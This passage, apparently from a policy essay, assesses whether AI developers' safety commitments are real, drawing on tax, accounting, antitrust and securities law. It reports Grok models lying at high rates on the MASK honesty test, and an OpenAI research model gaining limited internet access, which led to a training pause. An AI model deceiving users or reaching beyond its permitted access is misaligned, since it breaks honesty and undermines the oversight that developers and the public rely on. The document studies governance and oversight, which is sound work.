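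xAI had also found a cheap way to lower the rates. When it added a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, the scores fell to 21% and 54%. It left that instruction out of the prompt it deployed with the model, although it had written in its framework a month earlier that it directly instructed its models not to deceive. The instruction would not have brought the non-reasoning mode under the limit, but a company trying to meet the limit would have had an obvious reason to include it.

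The next model, Grok 4.1, scored 49% with reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying. The limit may have worked, if xAI kept training until the score fell below 50%, or the result may be luck. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by about three percentage points either way, so 49% hardly distinguishes a model that meets the limit from one that does not. Grok 4.1 also lied more often than Grok 4, whose score was already public.

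The framework that xAI (2025) wrote to comply with SB 53, dated December 30, kept the same limit and so gave it legal force from January. In April, Grok 4.20 scored well below the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) said the improvement may have come from the model following instructions better. xAI published no MASK score for the multi-agent version, because the test interfered with the agents' own instructions. In the next framework, dated June 30, xAI (2026) replaced the numerical limit in its account of loss-of-control risk with a process that ends in "an overall judgment". By then the limit was not blocking any model for which xAI had published a score.

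There is no public record of the limit delaying or stopping a release, and two releases went ahead with scores above it. On that evidence, the limit had little effect on deployment, though it may have affected training. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the scores that showed the limit had been exceeded.

The scores may also have overstated the problem. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. If a model that plays a dishonest character on request is not deceiving anyone, some of the earlier "lies" were harmless. That would be a good reason to correct the test and publish the old and new scores side by side, but it does not explain why xAI released models over the limit while the original test still applied.

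Even perfect compliance might have achieved little, because a rule can change a company's conduct without reducing the stated risk. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment.

### Two pauses

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their most valuable work, which is the kind of costly conduct that xAI's record lacks.

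On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay.

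Anthropic made other sacrifices. It moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

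The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors did not stop.

Six weeks is a measure of what Anthropic gave up by delaying, while 2 to 3 days is an estimate of how much later dangerous models will arrive. Neither number measures whether the delay achieved its main aim, which Amodei said was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. If Anthropic's security in January would stop a thief who could have succeeded in November, the delay was useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

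The delay is also weak evidence about Anthropic's written commitments. The company had removed its promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February, and Amodei attributed the delay to a recent decision, not to a term of that policy. xAI released models that exceeded its numerical limit, while Anthropic delayed its next model after giving up its promise to pause, which is the opposite of what someone who read only the two companies' frameworks would have predicted.

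OpenAI's pause was shorter and had a more obvious cause. On September 20 the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

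The incident alone is enough to explain the pause, although eleven days without training on its best models was a real sacrifice for OpenAI and the new controls are a lasting change. A chemical company would also shut down a plant after a leak, whether or not it had published a safety policy. OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models may also have played a part, since OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three weeks earlier. If records showed that the promise made OpenAI stop sooner or wait longer than it would have just to repair the fault, the promise would deserve some of the credit.

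In early September, before either of these pauses, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions". One voluntary pause gives the public little to rely on, because the company can choose not to stop next time.

### The compute promised in 2023

A promise of resources should be easier to judge than a promise to stop, because someone can count the resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so the promise could help OpenAI recruit whether or not the team ever received the computing power.

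The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

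If Fortune's sources were right, the promise did not control how OpenAI divided its computing power. A good way to test such a promise is to look at how the company handles internal requests for computing power. A manager who needs processors for a product launch and is bound by a 20% rule will take them from somewhere other than the safety team's share. If the manager can refuse the safety team, the rule has no effect when both need the same processors, which is when it matters.

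OpenAI's wording made the promise harder to check. The company did not specify whether the team would get 20% of the 2023 supply every year, an equal part of that 20% each year, or most of it at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it dissolved the team, though it had removed the group that was supposed to use the computing power. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total supply grew eightfold over the four years, the promised amount would be 2.5% of the total, far less than a reader who remembered only "20% for safety" would have expected.

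### How purpose is proved

Taxpayers rarely admit that a deal was meant to save tax, so courts infer purpose from what people wrote and did at the time. Forvis Mazars lists board papers, internal memos, financial models and messages to outside parties as useful evidence, and says that documents made during planning count for more than explanations written after the deal. A forecast that models the tax saving in detail but barely mentions the business weakens the taxpayer's case. Timing can be equally revealing, as when Liberty Global carried out its steps in the last days of December.

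Promoters design tax schemes and sell them to many clients, and their sales materials show what the buyers thought they were buying. In *Kadau v. Commissioner* (2025), the Tax Court considered an insurance arrangement that its promoter had marketed for its tax benefits. The court also examined whether the arrangement made sense as insurance, and the record included pricing that differed from ordinary commercial practice. The marketing and the pricing together undermined the claim that the business had wanted protection from risk.

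AI developers leave similar evidence. Drafts of a framework may show which limits the company considered and whether it already knew how its next model would score. Minutes of a release meeting may show whether anyone treated a limit as a reason to delay the release. A law firm or consultant might advertise a framework that satisfies SB 53 with the fewest duties, and a developer that bought it for that reason would resemble a promoter's client.

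The dates in xAI's case deserve this kind of scrutiny. xAI wrote in its announcement of the coding model, which TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* dates to August 28, that it had "quietly released" the model a week before under the codename sonic. So it released the model publicly at about the time it published the limit. It replaced the model several times during that period, and the early versions may have scored differently from the final one. But xAI either knew the score and published a limit it did not mean to apply, or released the model before checking it against the limit, and internal test dates would show which.

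Evidence of purpose is most useful when the effect is uncertain, as with Grok 4.1's score of 49%. Outsiders saw only that the score was just under the limit. If the records showed that an early version scored 55% and that the team postponed the release to train it further because of the limit, we would know that the limit changed what xAI did. If they showed that nobody mentioned the limit until a lawyer filled in the model card, the score would not be evidence that the limit had any effect.

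However, a good motive cannot replace an effect. A team may sincerely want its biological test to catch dangerous models, and the test may still miss them. *Alternative Carbon Resources v. United States*, a 2019 tax case described by Forvis Mazars, shows the same gap. A company claimed nearly $20 million in credits for selling an alternative fuel mixture. Congress had created the credit on purpose, and the company really did deliver the mixture. But the company had not sold it "for use as fuel", as the law required, and the courts treated the deliveries as disposal. A developer can likewise run every test in its framework and deliver every report to its managers, but if no result could change their decision, the tests do not serve the purpose the public values them for.

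The tax rule should not carry over in full. A tax court requires a non-tax purpose as well as an effect because it is deciding whether the taxpayer deserves a benefit. The United Kingdom's anti-abuse rule also considers whether the arrangement was reasonable. People who live with the risk from a model mainly need the safeguard to work. A company that secures its weights only because it fears its rivals has still secured them, so the safeguard is not a sham. The motive does help predict whether the safeguard will last, since the company may relax its security if the rivals stop being a threat.

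### Measurement, quiet thresholds and other causes

Tax law can compare profit and tax savings because both are in dollars. Safety has no such unit, and cost is a poor substitute. The sentence that xAI left out of Grok 4 Fast's prompt would have cost almost nothing and would have cut the dishonesty rate by more than half in the reasoning mode, while an expensive security programme might protect the wrong computers. A judge should therefore assess a commitment's result separately from its cost, in whatever unit fits the risk, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard stops. This approach can identify a commitment that changed nothing, just as the Court could decide *Knetsch* without a percentage. However, it will not produce a ratio like the 2.5% in the tax example, and it cannot rank stronger security against a later release.

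A commitment is harder to judge when its conditions are never met. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model above a biological capability threshold, and none of its models reaches it. The promise may still have changed what the company did. The company may have removed dangerous biology papers from the training data to stay below the threshold, or hired a security team a year early in case a model crossed it. A judge can look for such preparations in budgets, hiring plans and rejected designs, especially ones that date from before the company knew its test results. If there are none, the company's word is the only evidence that the threshold shaped its plans.

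A threshold can also bias the tests of whether a model has crossed it. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But given the pressure he describes, a company's finding that no model has crossed a threshold is weak evidence of safety when crossing it would place a heavy burden on the company. The more burdensome a commitment would be, the more its judge needs someone outside the company to repeat the tests.

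Something other than the safety commitment may also have caused the costly conduct. A delay in training might come from late chips, a bug or a shortage of electricity, and a company would prefer to attribute it to safety. Plans from before the delay would help rule this out, as would evidence that the chips were ready and idle. If competitors with no such commitment slowed down at the same time, that would suggest a shared cause, such as a shortage of parts.

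The best sign that a safety condition caused a delay is that the delay ends when the company meets the condition, and not before. Amodei said Anthropic's delay would last until January because alignment and security had to reach a higher standard. If the work takes longer than expected and Anthropic keeps waiting, the standard determines when training starts. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic met the standard or just reached the date, unless it publishes the standard and how it decided that it had met it.

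## Finding who holds control

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he could delay its next model, but a chief executive who can start a delay can usually also end it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people outside management have some power too. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation whose safety committee can halt a release, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. Legal documents grant these powers, but that does not prove that anyone could use them against the company's wishes. Accountants and antitrust judges have had to work out who controls an organisation when its documents are a poor guide, and their methods can help identify what to ask about AI companies.

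### Enron's outside investors

A company that controls another normally has to include the other's debts and losses in its own accounts, a practice called consolidation. In the 1990s a looser convention applied to special-purpose entities, which companies set up for a single task such as holding an investment. A company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, kept that money at risk and controlled the entity. The company could lend or guarantee the rest.

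The energy company Enron used many of these entities. In 1997 it needed a new outside partner for an investment partnership called JEDI to keep JEDI's debts out of its accounts. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee, set up an entity called Chewco to buy the departing partner's share for $383 million, nearly all of it borrowed. Three per cent of that was about $11.5 million. Chewco's owners borrowed most of this sum too, from Barclays, which demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. That cash came from JEDI. More than half of the "outside" money was therefore never at risk, and an Enron employee ran the supposedly independent investor.

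In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have consolidated both entities from 1997. The correction removed $405 million of profit over four years and added $628 million of debt to the accounts for 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy the next month.

Enron broke the convention, but the convention was weak even when companies followed it. An investor who supplies 3% of the money cannot easily resist the company that supplies or guarantees the other 97%.

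The body that sets American accounting standards replaced the convention in 2003 with rules for "variable interest entities", which it revised in 2009. Under the revised rules, a company must consolidate one of these entities if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from the entity. Suppose a drug company sets up an entity to develop one medicine. An outside investor pays $1 million for all the voting shares. The drug company lends the entity $50 million, which it will lose if the medicine fails, and a contract lets the drug company choose the trials. The investor can elect a board, but the drug company directs the research and would bear most of the losses, so it must consolidate the entity.

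The rules also discount a right to dismiss whoever is in charge unless one party can use it alone. If twenty investors must all agree, they are unlikely to dismiss that person.

### One decision-maker or several

American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. Courts therefore have to decide when two organisations are really one.

In 1972 the Copperweld Corporation bought Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal officer started a competing firm, Copperweld warned his machinery supplier that it might take legal action, and the supplier cancelled his order. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against him. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed the verdict because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of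 interest". Regal had its own managers and legal identity, but the amount of freedom Copperweld usually allowed it made no difference, because Copperweld could take full control whenever Regal stopped serving its interests.

The National Football League tried a similar defence. Its 32 teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which in 2000 agreed to give Reebok an exclusive licence for caps. American Needle, a manufacturer that lost its own licence, sued, and the league answered that the joint company was a single business and could not conspire with itself. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Each team had its own owner and its own profits, and the teams competed with one another for fans and merchandise sales. When they voted in the joint company, they were still "independent centers of decisionmaking". The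 Court ruled only that the teams had to defend the licence as an agreement between them, and left open whether it was illegal.

An AI developer has to prove the reverse of what Copperweld proved. Copperweld escaped liability because its subsidiary had no will of its own, whereas a developer that points to an oversight body needs that body to have one. These cases and the accounting rules lead to six questions:

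1. Who appoints the body's members, and who can remove them?
2. What information reaches it, and who decides what to send?
3. Does it have its own staff and money?
4. Can anyone override it or amend its powers away?
5. Who loses if it says no, and what could they do about it?
6. Has it ever refused anything?

The accounting test only partly applies to AI safety. It identifies whoever has both power over an entity and a financial stake in it, because that party should report the entity's debts. A good safety overseer has power but no financial stake, so that it gains nothing by approving a release. The test also leaves out the losses of the people who would suffer most from a catastrophic accident, because they have no shares, loans or votes.

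### Five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board had firm control of the company in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, its directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote to overrule them, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On November 17 the directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

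OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and no court ruled otherwise. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so hiring the staff would have given it much of what a buyer gets in a licence-and-hire deal, without the board's consent. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

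The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. In the accounting rules' terms, research was the activity that mattered most, and it depended on the employees, who also stood to bear much of the loss.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares these events at OpenAI with a dispute between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, state divestments and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In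 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights, which they had been trying to prevent. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

OpenAI disputes that safety was the issue. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the company, whose March 2024 summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The case is therefore a better test of formal power than of a safety veto. A committee that holds back one model because of a fault it can describe would ask staff to accept much less than a board that dismisses a popular leader with little explanation, so the committee might well succeed where the 2023 board failed.

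### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The failed dismissal also put the nonprofit's power at risk. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the dismissal set off the company's effort to restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But OpenAI is a Delaware charity with assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They negotiated with the company for more than a year and allowed a different plan in October 2025.

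Under that plan the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company. Microsoft owns slightly more, at 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

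The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power exclusive, so others may have it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or give other shareholders a vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions.

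The body closest to release decisions is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below every threshold in the company's own policies. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is much stronger than the usual duty to balance the two. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring, calls the rule "a critical foundational requirement".

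Under the memorandum, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. He also receives the information the company's board regularly gets, and anything else the board is sent about safety. If managers keep a test result from the board, the clause does not entitle Kolter to see it. This is a real weakness, given that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said the 2023 board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

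The company must also give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Chewco's owners had no such right against Enron. Still, if the committee relies on the company's employees to examine a model, those employees' careers, and often their savings, will depend on the company.

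The weakest part of the design is who sits on the two boards. Nearly every director of the Foundation is also a director of the company. California and Delaware required only two Foundation directors, one of them Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. For the Foundation's board to stop a release the company's board had approved, most of the directors would have to overrule themselves. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board. Under the reasoning in *Copperweld*, an outsider could fairly treat the two boards as one decision-maker with a few dissenters.

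OpenAI can argue that the overlap matters less on safety because both boards must put the same mission first, and that directors who know the business well are harder to mislead. The memorandum also requires yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. These points are reasonable, but they depend on the directors independently judging a release they may already have approved in another role.

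The states made the structure harder to amend. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to lose its sole right to appoint directors, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's agreement. The notice gives the Attorney General time to go to court, but not a veto. The Attorney General has since sued OpenAI and named the Foundation as a defendant. Fried expects pressure from the stock market, and told Gioino that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if investors dislike the structure. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, though "it may be a while", as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

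When the restructuring closed, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended it by saying the Foundation would have more money for its charitable work as the company succeeded. This also gives the Foundation a reason not to say no to the company. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. A refusal that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has promised for health and AI safety.

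In November 2023, the nonprofit tried to do something close to imposing its values on the business, and failed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen overlooked that attempt when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values. The safety committee's record is harder to judge. In an interview with the Associated Press soon after the restructuring, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it has stopped any models or approved them all.

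### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury rejected his claims, which Tabios (2026) put at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict left OpenAI's 2025 structure in place.

The verdict does not endorse that structure, since the jury did not have to decide whether the Foundation could stop a dangerous release. The testimony is more relevant. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. If they were right, the old board lacked reliable information as well as the employees' support, and would have struggled to judge a release even if everyone had obeyed it. However, the former directors had lost a bitter dispute with Altman, and according to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, his conduct did not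 require his removal.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes Anthropic's oversight body as five trustees with no financial interest in the company, chosen for their expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number has grown over time, and the Trust now elects four of the seven.

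The trustees also choose their own successors. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who like the others holds no equity (Anthropic, 2026). Under the test in *American Needle*, the trustees' interests are separate from management's in a way that the OpenAI Foundation's are not, because the trustees would lose nothing by refusing.

The trustees of Anthropic's Trust cannot directly refuse anything. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic says in its own filing that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and their directors would then have to outvote the rest of the board.

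For part of 2026, the directors elected by Anthropic's Trust might not have been able to outvote the others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), one of the Trust's directors resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. Anyone who read only that the Trust elects a majority of the board would have missed this. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so Anthropic had not taken it away.

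Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 changed the rest of the structure. Ordinary investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), this share lets the founders' company fill the three seats that the Trust does not, while Google and Amazon, two of the largest outside investors, hold stock that has no vote on general matters.

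Because the Trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trustees must give the committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei has a chance to object before the people who oversee her choose a colleague.

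### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it called the design experimental and let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing as the Trust gained power. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the stockholders' power to change the Trust might let investors get rid of it whenever it became inconvenient.

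Fried considers the override the best feature of the design. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will not go too far, and that investors with that protection will not need to work around the trustees as Unilever did. His argument is persuasive if the aim is an arrangement that lasts. But the override is a serious concession for anyone who wants a body that can stop a profitable but dangerous release, because investors would be most likely to overrule a refusal that costs them a great deal.

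He was speaking in June, before the public offering gave the founders their majority. Mowshowitz has since read the company's filing and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the override no longer mainly protects investors, because its most important holders are now the executives whom the Trust's directors supervise and employees whose pay depends partly on the share price. OpenAI's employees and managers together defeated its board in 2023, even though they had no vote.

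The details are hard to check, and readers can't assess a veto without seeing the clause that cancels it. Before the offering, the company's charter allowed the Trust's stock to be converted only with the Trust's consent, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

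In the filing, Anthropic defends the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and explains its plans for later changes as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility". There is a sensible case for this arrangement, because neither outside shareholders who want faster growth nor the suppliers that finance the company's computing can take over the board. The founders' power is also temporary. Once most of them have left, the Class F share disappears and the Trust becomes the strongest force in the company. But the arrangement protects the mission from investors much better than from the founders, who for now decide what to release.

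### The cost of saying no

Refusing to release a model would be expensive for Anthropic. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, whether or not it has a new model to sell. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A lender in that position has no vote on a release, but a long delay could leave Anthropic without the revenue it needs to get the money. This is why the accounting rules on control cover contracts as well as voting shares. Zinner notes that such rights do not show that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. The company also expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering, enough to cover more than a year of those payments, so it can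 better afford a delay than before.

Nobody outside the company has seen the Trust tested. Amodei announced the six-week training delay as Anthropic's decision, not the Trust's, and Fried describes the arrangement as untried. The absence of a public conflict could mean that the trustees agree with management or that they expect to lose if they intervene.

Some evidence would distinguish between the two explanations. Board minutes showing that the Trust's directors outvoted the founders on a release, and that the company complied, would be stronger evidence than any clause in the charter. It would also help to know whether the trustees have ever hired their own experts to check what management told them. The trustees could disclose some of this in the Trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report, first published in 2026.

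## Comparing public claims with practice

A company that describes its safety work to the public must do so truthfully, no matter who controls its releases or how loosely it worded its framework. A judge can enforce that duty by comparing records of what the company told people and what it did, without a theory of what a good safety commitment contains. Securities and consumer-protection law both work this way, and California used this approach against OpenAI in November 2026.

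### The auditors' footnote

In 1962 the Continental Vending Machine Corporation was running out of cash, partly because of its president, Harold Roth. Continental lent money to Valley Commercial, a finance company that Roth also ran. Valley lent about the same amount to Roth, who used it to trade shares. By February 1963 Valley owed Continental $3.9 million and could not repay it, because Roth could not repay Valley. Roth and his family pledged securities to cover the debt.

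In a footnote to the accounts, Continental's auditors told shareholders that Valley had assigned "certain marketable securities" to Continental, and that these were worth more than Valley's debt minus what Continental owed Valley. Subtracting the roughly $1 million that Continental owed left a debt of $2.9 million, and the auditors valued the securities at $2.98 million. But nobody was entitled to subtract the $1 million, because Valley had pledged Continental's notes to two banks. About 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose value if Continental was never repaid. The auditors also didn't disclose that the money had gone to Roth. Five days after Continental mailed the accounts, the securities were worth $395,000.

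The government prosecuted three of the accountants. Eight leading members of the profession testified that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote met generally accepted standards, which did not require auditors to reveal what the securities were or where Valley's money had gone. The defendants asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if they had wilfully departed from those standards. He refused, and told the jurors that the "critical test" was whether the accounts fairly presented Continental's position, and that following the standards was persuasive but not conclusive evidence of good faith.

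The jury convicted all three, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Simon* (1969). Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that accounting standards guide auditors who have no reason to doubt that a company's managers are honest. These auditors knew that the president had been taking the company's money, and shareholders would have wanted to know that more than anything else in the accounts.

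*Simon* was a criminal case, so prosecutors had to prove that the accountants knew the accounts were misleading and meant to deceive. Following the profession's standards would usually be good evidence that they had acted in good faith. An AI developer can similarly point to a framework that covers all ten subjects listed in SB 53 and matches industry practice, but the framework can still mislead if it describes careful monitoring when managers know that nobody was watching the riskiest tests. Following industry standards is also a weaker defence for an AI developer than it was for the auditors, because accountants had spent decades agreeing on their standards and AI developers have only begun.

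### What counts as a misstatement

A misstatement claim usually has three elements: the company stated a fact, the statement was false or misleading, and it mattered to the audience.

A claim must state a fact, so vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, doesn't count. Nobody can prove that a company does not take safety "seriously", so courts assume that reasonable people don't rely on such words. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is an example. A company that claims to record every action its models take during testing has stated a fact, because someone can check whether the recordings exist.

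Opinions are harder to classify. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors will assume the company had a sensible basis for it. Similarly, a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" would probably mislead its readers if nobody had tested the safeguards.

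A statement can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Only the second child has told a half-truth. Under the main rule against securities fraud, a company's silence is not enough for liability unless some other law requires it to speak.

Suppose a developer monitors 60 of its 100 most dangerous test runs. If it claims to monitor all of them, the statement is false. If it writes only "we monitor our dangerous test runs", most readers will think it means all of them, so it has told a half-truth. If it writes that it monitors 60 out of 100, or publishes nothing, it has deceived nobody, but the 40 unmonitored runs are just as dangerous.

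Whether a statement matters depends on the audience that the law protects. In securities cases, a court asks whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the statement important. To prove fraud, the government must usually also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Consumer-protection law is easier to use because the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove intent, and under California's Unfair Competition Law the state only has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived.

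### SolarWinds' security statement

The closest precedent for a case about a safety framework is the SEC's suit against SolarWinds, which makes network management software for businesses and government agencies. In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in a software update. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the update. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over what they had told the public about SolarWinds' defences.

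Since late 2017 SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described its password rules, its limits on employees' access and other controls. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC's fraud claims over that statement go ahead, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*. SolarWinds had also praised its security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that he dismissed the fraud claims over those statements because he considered them too general for investors to rely on.

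The SEC's allegations about the Security Statement were easy to check. SolarWinds had said it used strong passwords, but the SEC alleged that the password for one server was "solarwinds123". SC Media reports that the judge also noted the allegation that many employees had unrestricted administrator access. In passages quoted by TechTarget, he called many of the alleged misstatements about access controls "flat falsehoods", and found them important because SolarWinds sold to customers who cared greatly about security. At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

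Writing the statement for customers didn't help SolarWinds. Fenwick, a law firm, points out that the statement stayed on a public website after SolarWinds sold shares to the public, so investors could read it too. Morrison Foerster concludes in *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* that a company that publishes specific details about its security must make them complete and accurate.

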